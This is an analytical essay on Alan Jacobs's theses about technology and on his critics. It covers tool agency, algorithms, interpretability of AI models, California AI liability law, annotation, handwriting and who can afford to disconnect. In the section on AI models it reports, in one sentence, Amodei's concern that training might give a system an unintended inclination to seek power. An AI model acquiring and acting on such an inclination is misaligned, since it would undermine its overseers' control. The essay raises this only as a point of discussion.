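By this point, the two sides agreed about most of the facts. Jacobs had called it "naïve and destructive" to say that Facebook or nuclear power is "just a tool." He had also written of working "against the grain of a technology" (38), which makes sense only if technologies favor some uses over others. In 2016 he also discussed an argument between the philosopher Richard Rorty and the novelist Umberto Eco about whether a screwdriver's design determines its use. Rorty claimed the right to see it as something to scratch an ear with. Eco answered that it was too sharp and too long for the hand to control inside an ear. Jacobs sides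 with Eco about the screwdriver but admires the refusal to accept such limits as final.

They still disagree about how saying that tools "want" things affects the people who say it. O'Gorman expects it to make them more alert to the power of their tools. Jacobs and Sacasas expect it to give people an excuse, and Sacasas fears that "what the algorithm wanted" will become the new "I was just following orders." These are predictions about behavior, and none of the three offered evidence for them. Either effect is possible, since a mother who says that a game wants all her son's time might give up or might delete the game.

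Jacobs's translation also creates a problem for thesis 40. If a button reflects what its designers want, then "we want, with technology as our instrument" is true of the designers, but the person who pushes the button may be serving someone else's purpose. It therefore matters who Jacobs's "we" is, a question Julia Ticona asked in her contribution.

In 2016, Jacobs returned to O'Gorman and asked a new question, "What would it mean to be without will and yet wanting?" He quotes only O'Gorman's first post, though the second had tried to answer this by appealing to instincts and bodily desires. That answer is good, because a person who is fasting wants food without willing to eat. Jacobs needs the distinction himself, since akrasia requires people to want things other than what they have resolved to do. He does better when he asks how a button can want "as much as" O'Gorman does if it wants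 in a different and unexplained way.

Yet near the end of the same version, Jacobs moves closer to O'Gorman's view. He discusses Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind man who no longer perceives his cane but perceives *with* it. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whether the man's self begins at the handle, at the tip or halfway along, and called the questions nonsense because the cane is part of the circuit by which he finds his way. Jacobs concludes that nobody can erase the difference between self and tool or make it absolute. He therefore rejects as illusions both the cyborg's perfect fusion with machines and the model in which tools are neutral and "malleable by our intentions."

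It is hard to see how that leaves room for the hacker model of bending tools to one's will, which Jacobs kept. Even in his commentary on that model, he says his feelings about Twitter and his laptop remind him of Gollum, who both loves and hates a magic ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. He quotes the wizard Gandalf: "He had no will left in the matter." Jacobs ends the quotation just before Gandalf says that the Ring looks after itself and that the Ring, not Gollum, decided things.

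### Algorithms and the people who write them

Jacobs had told O'Gorman that people who believe tools have desires may end up forgetting that humans write algorithms. In thesis 54 he calls this the contemporary "pathetic fallacy," a term that the Victorian critic John Ruskin coined for the error of seeing human feelings in nature. Ruskin's example was a line of verse about "the cruel, crawling foam," and he thought that only a mind unhinged by grief would see foam that way. In 2016, Jacobs compared this with a claim in a March 2015 *New York Times* article that algorithms now created "a shocking amount" of what its readers read. The article never mentioned the people who had written the algorithms. Jacobs thinks incomprehension has unhinged people's minds as grief once did. This is a little hard on the *Times*, because a writer can say that a combine harvester cut the wheat without forgetting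 that engineers built it.

Jacobs suspects that people also want to obey (56–57). He quotes the villain Loki from the film *The Avengers*, who tells a crowd that humans crave subjugation, and C. S. Lewis, who said he was "born to adore and obey." Jacobs says both may be right. He doesn't explain how, but the remarks about idols suggest that the wish to worship is sound and that a machine is the wrong thing to worship.

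Thesis 58 comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok: "Any sufficiently advanced logic is indistinguishable from stupidity." Tabarrok had begun the sentence with "Perhaps," and he was making nearly the opposite complaint. *The Rise of Opaque Intelligence*, his post on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes Orion, the system that plans routes for UPS drivers. Orion may send a driver to a neighborhood in the morning and back again later that day, which some drivers thought made no sense. Tabarrok believed the system could find small savings that they couldn't see. He remembered delivering packages in Toronto, where he once changed the order of his stops to shorten the trip and his boss shouted at him because one customer needed a package sooner. Once he heard the reason, he could at least see the sense in it, whereas Orion's drivers had to follow instructions without being given a reason.

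If the drivers erred, it was by trusting an algorithm too little, so they are poor evidence for the credulity that Jacobs complains of. But if drivers can't tell advanced logic from stupidity, as Tabarrok's rule implies, they might also follow a bad route because they trust the algorithm that chose it.

A guest contributor to The Hedgehog Review argued that many creators of algorithms want users to credit them with a certain power and have shielded users from the details. The contributor recommended that users respond with "intellectual humility," without fear, veneration or mockery, so that they can try to see at least a little of what the algorithms are doing. This supports Jacobs's suspicion of the makers, but the warning against mockery also applies to him, because in thesis 55 he compares people who forget where algorithms come from to someone welcoming "our new insect overlords."

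Jacobs's doubts about the Turing test come from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who wrote that it "cuts both ways" (59). When a machine passes, it may have become smarter, or the judges may have lowered their standards. By 2016 Jacobs had turned this into his own thesis that the test's "real function" is establishing "our level of credulity and submissiveness before algorithms." The objection is strong against the version he describes, in which a questioner faces a single hidden entity. In Alan Turing's original game, however, the questioner talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is which, so a judge whose low standards made both seem clever would still have to choose between them. Jacobs's other complaint, that such a test yields only "an impression of the moment" (60), applies to both versions.

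Jacobs returns to responsibility in thesis 61: "To attribute intelligence to something is to disclaim responsibility for its use." This is false as a general rule, since people consider sheepdogs intelligent but still expect a farmer whose dog kills a neighbor's lamb to pay for it. It is more plausible as a warning that people who call something intelligent may be tempted to disclaim responsibility for using it. Jacobs left the thesis out in 2016 and gave no reason.

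### Behavior that nobody wrote

In 2015 Jacobs could dismiss talk about what algorithms do by pointing to the people who wrote them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) why this no longer works so well. He says that an ordinary program does something, such as let a customer tip a delivery driver, because a person specifically programmed it to. Generative AI systems, which produce text or images, are "grown more than they are built." People choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training method, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. The system's procedures take shape during training, and its makers have to discover them afterwards.

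Researchers have traced a few of the steps by which language models reach their answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model activates an internal representation of Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce the answer Austin. No programmer wrote those steps. Amodei reports that his company found over thirty million such representations, or "features," in one medium-sized model, and he suspects that even a small model may contain a billion. He has a commercial interest in making his products sound powerful, but their opacity also costs him business, since, as he notes, lenders can't use such systems for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

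So "humans write algorithms" still holds for the training method, but not for much of what training produces. The drivers could not follow how Orion reached its results, but engineers at UPS presumably could. The engineers of a large AI model are in something like the drivers' position. Amodei also thinks training might give a system an unintended inclination to seek power. That would be a harder case for Jacobs than any button, since he could not attribute the want to a designer. Sacasas could still reply that a system must be able to feel in order to want anything.

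A California law of 2025 separates the question of whether a machine can act from the question of who should answer for the results. Under the law, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in court that it "autonomously caused the harm." The law therefore covers a company that uses a system it didn't write. The state defines artificial intelligence as something that "varies in its level of autonomy," according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, so legislators were willing to call a machine autonomous but not to accept its autonomy as an excuse. That is good evidence against thesis 61 as a general rule, though they thought the law necessary, which suggests that Jacobs was right about the temptation. Defendants may still present evidence about whether they could have foreseen the harm, and those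 who can't explain a system may find it easier to say that its behavior surprised them.

Jacobs has since quoted Amodei's passage and argued alongside it that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, simulate the products of thinking so that companies can sell those products, and that thinking itself is irrelevant to the business. He has also described the models as conduits for the rationality and irrationality of the people whose writing they learned from. In 2015 he traced algorithms to their programmers, but he now traces the models to everyone whose words they were trained on. This is a better answer to the problem of authorship, but it doesn't prove that the models can't think, since people also learn to think partly from other people's words.

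### Agents of the powers

Jacobs departed furthest from the 2015 theses in *Something Happened By Us*, an essay published in The New Atlantis in spring 2022. The title comes from Jacob Chansley, the "QAnon Shaman" who joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Chansley wrote from jail that he was struggling to piece together "all that happened to us, around us, and by us." Jacobs says that such statements are often mere evasions of responsibility, as he would have said in 2015. He then asks whether some of them might be honest reports from people driven to act by something other than their own will.

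His argument depends on two senses of "agent." Philosophers usually mean someone who acts for himself. In ordinary usage, an agent acts on behalf of another, as a literary agent does for an author. A man under compulsion therefore lacks agency in the philosophers' sense but may also be the unwilling agent of whatever compels him. Jacobs calls the compelling forces "Principalities and Powers," a phrase from St. Paul, and calls social media "the best agents yet developed" for them. He describes the demonic as a network, not as the invisible villains of popular imagination, and borrows from Michel Foucault the idea that power works through countless small everyday relations and not from a center.

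This is partly consistent with Jacobs's 2015 position, because social media are agents only in the dependent sense and still want nothing for themselves. But in 2015 he told O'Gorman to look behind the button for the people who designed it. Now he looks behind the algorithms and writes, "We find no human actors in this analysis of power," adding that people who serve such power are not responsible for it "in any meaningful way." He also quotes the novelist Zadie Smith on the "unseen actors" who harvest data from people in order to modify them. In 2015 he would surely have called these actors executives and engineers.

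Jacobs also changed his mind about the will. The hacker needed only imagination and determination, but in 2022 Jacobs tells readers who are provoked to anger by a tweet that they face powers that "the mere exercise of will" cannot overcome. He distinguishes the possessed, who have no volition left, from the oppressed, who can still resist or at least wish to. To describe the oppressed, he quotes Paul, "what I will to do, that I do not practice." This is akrasia, which Jacobs treated in 2015 as the real explanation behind talk of outside powers and now attributes to those powers. He asks readers only to "consider the possibility," and the essay is better at describing how compulsion feels than at explaining what causes it.

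His later remarks on AI support both views. He has repeated the passage about the puny will when writing about people who can't stop consulting chatbots. But he has also praised the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for treating AI as a "normal technology," a tool that people can and should control. In another piece he retold the musician Brian Eno's story of urging Yamaha engineers to make a synthesizer easier to program, only to hear that everyone just used the preset sounds. Jacobs concluded that a person's fingers are the synthesizer's way of getting its presets played, which sounds like O'Gorman's view. When a friend objected, Jacobs explained that he was criticizing the people who make such devices.

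## Commentary, handwriting and disconnection as remedies

Much of the practical advice in the 2015 theses is about how to avoid writing in whatever way the technology makes easiest, like a musician who plays only a synthesizer's preset sounds. Jacobs wants people to write commentary on each other's work, to write by hand at least sometimes, and to remember what it is like to be offline. He also hopes someone will build a cooperative alternative to the big internet companies. Some of his critics doubted that these habits would do what he expected, and one pointed out that many people are in no position to take them up.

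### Whether digital text favors commentary

Jacobs hopes for a revival of commentary, and he thinks digital technology is ready for it but people's attitudes are hindering it. Since the Romantics, writers have prized originality and looked down on commentary as late and second-hand, so people who post comments resent being mere respondents. In the 2016 version in The New Atlantis, he adds the writer Paul Ford's remark that the fundamental question of the web is "Why wasn't I consulted."

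Jacobs takes his remedy for the resentment from the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that understanding "comes to fruition only in the response." On this view, readers come to understand a text by agreeing or arguing with it, so commentary is part of reading rather than a lesser kind of writing. Jacobs borrows his ideal sequence, "submission, recovery, comment," from the literary critic Frank Kermode. A reader is overwhelmed by a few lines of poetry, recovers, and then looks for something to say. Jacobs asks which technologies support this sequence and lists seven possibilities, including a neighborhood book club, teaching literature in a prison and writing in the margins of library books. Only two of the seven need the internet, so the list is odd support for a claim about digital text.

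When McClay asked Jacobs what he had learned from trying various blog formats, he answered, "I have learned to be unhappy." Jacobs put some of the blame on design. He complained that Medium, a popular publishing site, hid comments until a reader clicked on them and showed only those the author had approved. His model was a page of the Talmud, where commentary surrounds the text it discusses, and he was testing a blog plugin called CommentPress to see whether it could do something similar.

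Andrew Piper agreed in The Hedgehog Review that commentary had once been a high form of writing, but he explained this differently. Before printing, readers spent much of their time copying texts by hand, and few people would be flippant about a text they had just spent weeks copying. Piper thinks this labor taught them to put another writer's point of view ahead of their own. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because scholars kept writing long commentaries on Scripture and the classics for centuries after printing made it unnecessary to copy them by hand.

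Piper prefers annotation to commentary. A comment usually sits below the text as a separate piece of writing, while an annotation attaches to a particular passage, can branch off in several directions and need never be finished. He says nobody teaches students to write either kind. From elementary school to the doctorate, they start with a blank page, and he wants schools to teach commentary instead of self-expression.

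Nicholas Carr doubts that culture is holding the technology back. In *Write-only*, a post on his blog Rough Type, he argues that people are using the tools as their designers intended. Cut-and-paste and hypertext, he says, turn a finished work into raw material and encourage readers to approach it like graffiti artists rather than monks. Carr admits to exaggerating a bit, and recalls that early blogs were more for readers than for writers. The same two functions also help commentators, who can quote a passage exactly and link to the original. The software allows both kinds of writing, and a company can favor one by how it arranges the page, as Medium did.

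Carr also cited the failure of Third Voice, a late-1990s browser plug-in that let users comment on any web page and read each other's comments. Spammers and trolls arrived early, and publishers fought it, but Carr thinks it failed because hardly anyone took the trouble to install it. According to the *Wired* obituary he quotes, Third Voice had only a couple of hundred thousand users, though the reason given there for its failure was the web's dependence on advertising. Carr did not expect Hypothesis, the newer annotation service that Piper had in mind, to do much better.

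Hypothesis has done better than that, and now reports more than 75 million annotations and over a million users. Most of the activity takes place in college courses, through an app that connects to instructors' course software (DiRoberts, 2025, *Changes to Via, Hypothesis' proxy server for annotation*). The company has also restricted Via, a service that once let anyone, even without an account, enter a web page's address and see the page with annotations. In 2021 it limited Via to sites it had reviewed, and it planned to limit it further, to partners' sites, from February 2026. Readers can still annotate other pages with a browser extension.

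Piper's view has held up fairly well, since annotation has grown most where teachers assign it. Carr was wrong about the tool but may have been right about the public, because annotating for a grade doesn't show that a student would do it for pleasure.

Some authors don't want readers annotating their work, though Jacobs writes that commenting on a text acknowledges its worth and that silence would be disrespectful. Audrey Watters, who writes about education and technology, blocked the annotation service Hypothesis and a rival from her website. Stephen Downes reports that she objected to trolls and bigots who threatened her, and to companies that would profit from her work and control the conversation about it. Letting anyone annotate a text takes some control away from its author, and Watters's complaint is hard to reconcile with Jacobs's account of commentary as homage.

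### What writing by hand slows down

In 2016 Jacobs offered what he called "incontrovertible evidence" for thesis 62, on how technology makes once painless actions seem intolerable. Americans say that a family can't live on one income, he argued, but they forget how little their grandparents bought. Their grandparents had one bathroom, one car without air-conditioning, a small television with four stations and no dishwasher. This evidence is easier to dispute than he suggests. A family that gives up its dishwasher still has to pay for rent and medical care, and somebody, probably a grandmother, had to wash the dishes by hand and may not have found it painless.

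In thesis 64, Jacobs recommends writing by hand now and then as a reminder that people can have "second thoughts before the first ones are completely recorded." He told McClay that he uses handwriting to resist his own glibness, and that when he slows his thinking to the pace of his hand, he often finds that his confidence was misplaced. In 2016 he contrasted this with the history of writing tools, from clay tablets through shorthand to voice recognition, in which people have tried to record words as fast as they can think of them. He suspects that thought moves too fast and that writing improves when it slows to "the pace of the body."

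Some experimental evidence supports this. Medimorec and Risko, in *Effects of Disfluency in Writing*, tested what happens when skilled typists have to write less fluently. Participants typed essays with one or both hands, and text-analysis software rated some aspects of the one-handed writing higher, including the sophistication of its vocabulary, according to the University of Waterloo's *Slow down your typing to improve your writing* (2016). A richer vocabulary doesn't show that the writers reconsidered their ideas, but the result suggests that Jacobs was right about speed and that he could get some of the benefit by typing with one hand.

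Thesis 65 makes a bolder claim, that writing by hand will "revisit and refresh certain synaptic connections between mind and body." A widely reported 2024 study seemed to support this. The researchers recorded university students' brain activity and concluded that handwriting, unlike typing, produces patterns of connectivity that promote learning. Pinet and Longcamp (2025), in a critique that repeats the study's title, *Handwriting but not typewriting leads to widespread brain connectivity*, point out that the students didn't learn anything in the experiment, because they wrote familiar words over and over. When they typed, they had to use only the right index finger and could not see the words on a screen. Pinet and Longcamp add that handwriting may demand more of working memory because it is usually slower. They accept other evidence that handwriting helps people recognize letters and recall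 words, but that evidence doesn't show much about whether it helps a professor draft an essay.

In The Hedgehog Review, John Durham Peters questioned what Jacobs seemed to want from handwriting more than whether it works. He granted that the smallest choices in how people write make "worlds of difference," and cited Nietzsche, who trusted only the words that came to him while walking. But he objected to conflating technique with technology. "Technology" once meant the study of the productive arts, as in the name of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and now refers to devices of every kind. Techniques are what people do with their hands, voices and eyes. Since writing, typing and speaking all depend on technique, Peters saw no reason to call any of them purer or more original than the others.

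In thesis 66, Jacobs recommends shifting between typing, handwriting and speaking because the changes teach people how minds, bodies and technologies are related. He does not say that handwriting is purer, and his reasoning is consistent with Peters's own views. If small differences in technique matter as much as Peters says, Jacobs can recommend the pen simply for its effect on his sentences.

Peters also suspected that the theses were another story about opting out of technology. The background pictures on his computer showed tulips, a rising moon and desert sands, but not the carbon, minerals and labor that went into the machine. His students sent him YouTube videos about why everyone should unplug and go outside. He compared such advice to a con artist who wins people's trust by admitting the con. (Peters's own list of writings confirms that he wrote the post, despite The Hedgehog Review's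 index.) The charge suits a meditation app better than a notebook, which can't lead its owner back to a screen. It fits thesis 70 better, where Jacobs warns that the "always-connected" forget the pleasures of disconnection and then become impervious to them.

### Who can afford to disconnect

Julia Ticona asked in The Hedgehog Review who the always-connected were. Jacobs seemed to be picturing well-paid professionals with fast internet at home and at work. Ticona thought of a McDonald's worker whose shifts, set by an algorithm, might change with less than half a day's notice, and of the tenth of Americans who relied on a phone to get online and used it for banking, job applications and their children's homework. People who relied on their phones in this way were more likely to be young, poor and non-white. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 16 percent of American adults still had a smartphone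 but no broadband at home, and that this was especially common among people with lower incomes.

Four days before Ticona's post appeared, Jacobs had told McClay that few technologies are really compulsory, since most people could find a job without a computer "if we really, really wanted to." That was little help to the people Ticona had been interviewing. Her *The Future of Work* draws on interviews with more than forty low-wage workers in three cities. It describes a woman she calls Tiana, who stocks shelves at a large store and has found a second, seasonal job through Craigslist. Tiana has just learned that her hours for the next day have changed and has to work out who will look after her son. She never turns her phone off unless the battery is about to die.

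Tiana also called herself an "addict." She set an alarm during her breaks because she would lose track of time texting her sister about her son and checking her bank accounts. Jacobs might have called this akrasia. Ticona mostly blames unpredictable hours and the lack of affordable child care, and thinks workers like Tiana use their phones to create a safety net that nobody else provides.

Ticona's question about who "we" are goes beyond income. Jacobs had written that people credit technology with agency to escape responsibility, and she asked which people do this. Kevin Kelly had spent decades talking to technology executives, and his ideas often ended up in marketing. She described an Apple Watch commercial in which the watch runs by itself, with no person in sight. If companies pay for such images, people may believe that devices act on their own as much because of advertising as because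 they are weak-willed and want an excuse.

Jacobs replied in The New Atlantis that Ticona was "exactly right": the theses presumed a social location without saying what it was. He called for more ethnographies of how different people use technology and mentioned some of his earlier writing, including a discussion of African Christians who read the Bible on their phones. That writing was about differences in religious practice, though, while Ticona had asked about work and money.

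He then noted that most of his respondents had wanted him to separate individual choices from the large economic forces that limit them. He compared this with climate change, where environmentalists who used to urge families to recycle now said that only action at the highest level would help. Likewise, he thought boycotting Facebook or writing more by hand would not alter technopoly, Neil Postman's word for a society ruled by its technologies, but might change him. Jacobs considered recycling worthwhile only for its effect on the environment and otherwise an inconvenience, whereas sending a friend a postcard instead of a tweet was good in itself, even if no company noticed. He asked only that people not "confuse personal culture with social critique."

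This is a good answer to the claim that handwriting is pointless because it won't bring down Facebook, but Ticona's objection was that some people can't choose to disconnect at all, so personal culture is itself unequally available. Tiana could keep a diary by hand as easily as Jacobs could, but she can't leave her phone in a drawer for a day without risking the loss of a shift. A rule requiring her employer to post schedules two weeks ahead would do more to help her disconnect than any resolution of her own. The climate comparison has the same gap, since a person with no bus route can't decide to stop driving.

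In her dissertation, *Left to Our Own Devices*, Ticona (2016) goes further, concluding from 86 interviews with high- and low-status workers that coping with insecurity by phone reinforces the idea that individuals are responsible for problems they did not cause. She studied people who use their phones to get by, and people who give them up may be different. But if her conclusion holds for them too, private remedies can affect how people think about public problems, and Jacobs's two categories are harder to separate than he hoped.

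The 2016 version shows some sign that Jacobs had listened. He keeps the line about the always-connected but follows it with a warning that people are wrong to think they choose their tools freely, because "enormously powerful social forces", which he doesn't identify, press them toward certain ones.

### Cooperatives, conviviality and Daoism

Jacobs proposed a structural remedy in thesis 22, a digital Mondragon. In thesis 23 he says that the internet "groans in travail" waiting for someone like the priest who founded the original cooperatives. He doesn't explain how a digital Mondragon would work. Mondragon's members own the businesses that employ them, but most people who use a social network don't work for it, so it isn't clear whether the owners would be the engineers, the users or both. His examples of people with their own websites are closer to smallholders than to members of a cooperative.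 The open web may also be hardest to reach for the people with the least money. Jacobs notes that Facebook was offering free mobile access in several developing countries, but only to particular services.

The 2016 version ends with a standard for judging tools, Illich's conviviality, rather than a plan for building them. Illich defined conviviality as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence" and contrasted it with a life spent responding to demands from other people and a man-made environment. He thought that once a society had too little conviviality, no amount of industrial output could satisfy the needs that the output created. Jacobs writes that nothing is "more needful" now than recovering this idea and using it to change or replace existing tools. The standard is useful, but it doesn't sort devices neatly. When Tiana's employer changes her hours, she has to respond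 to the demand on her phone, but a minute later she uses the same phone to arrange with her sister who will mind the boy, so someone would have to change the job to make her life more convivial.

Five years later Jacobs had lost confidence that the idea would catch on. In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, a 2021 essay in The New Atlantis, he groups Illich and Postman with the physicist Ursula Franklin and the philosopher Albert Borgmann, and calls their shared argument the Standard Critique of Technology. According to this critique, powerful technologies come to dominate and reshape the people they are supposed to serve, so people should choose tools that fit human life and bring people together, such as a family table or a well-played musical instrument. Jacobs calls the critique "cogent and correct" but says it has not even slowed the movement toward technopoly.

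He can't be sure of that, since nobody knows how fast things would have moved without it. But he gives two reasons for its weakness: its authors wrote mostly in books, which few people read, and people are "lazy herd animals" who prefer whatever takes little effort and keeps them in step with their friends. Meanwhile, computer chips, lithium batteries and wireless networks have put increasingly powerful devices in people's pockets. He leaves out Ticona's explanation. Tiana keeps her phone on because she needs the work, and neither laziness nor a wish to fit in has much to do with it.

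Jacobs then turns to Daoism, which he says offers "a kind of alternative to critique itself" in *Cosmotechnics*, a post on his blog. He is a Christian and draws on Daoism as a philosophy, not as a religion. He follows Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, who argues that there are many "cosmotechnics" rather than a single thing called technology. Each connects the way a people makes things to its picture of the universe and of how to live in it. Carl Mitcham, writing in The Ellul Forum (2021), which reprinted Jacobs's essay, illustrates the idea with myths about the origin of tools. In the Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods, while in the Chinese one, three ancient leaders, two of them half human, work together to make people and give them fire.

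The essay centers on verse 80 of the *Tao Te Ching*, the founding text of Daoism. The verse describes a village whose people have tools that could speed up their work ten or a hundred times, as well as boats, carriages and weapons, but don't care to use them. They enjoy their food, look after their clothes and feel no need to leave. Jacobs admires them for leaving the machines unused rather than smashing them, as the Luddites did. He connects this with *wuwei*, or "acting without action," and with the humor of the Daoist sage, who smiles at technopoly and, if possible, ignores it. He thinks this gives people a picture of a good life, which the Standard Critique had only hinted at.

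Jacobs finds a fuller version in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *Always Coming Home* (1985). Its villagers have a terminal linked to a vast artificial intelligence, but most of them take no interest in it. Their librarian eventually gives away or destroys books, and readers copy out and annotate the passages they want, a method similar to Piper's. The librarian's view that "books are mortal" is harder to reconcile with Jacobs's earlier praise of commentary as the way old texts survive, an idea he took from Kermode.

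Jacobs called the essay "peculiar" in *Daoism and Cosmotechnics* (2021). Its main difficulty is practical. The villagers can ignore their tools because nothing they need depends on them. They have food, clothing and homes, and apparently no armed neighbor who threatens them. But a shift worker has to buy her food with wages from an employer who contacts her by phone. If people really are lazy herd animals, it is also hard to see why they would follow a sage when they would not follow Postman.

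Jacobs also has advice for people who build and control technology. He wants "a Daoist culture of coders" and officials who would bring the same restraint to decisions about lithium mining. He hopes that Silicon Valley's roots in the 1960s counterculture, with its taste for Eastern thought, might make this possible. This is the closest the essay comes to helping someone like Tiana. A programmer could refuse to write the software that changes a worker's hours at half a day's notice, though the company could then hire someone else to write it.
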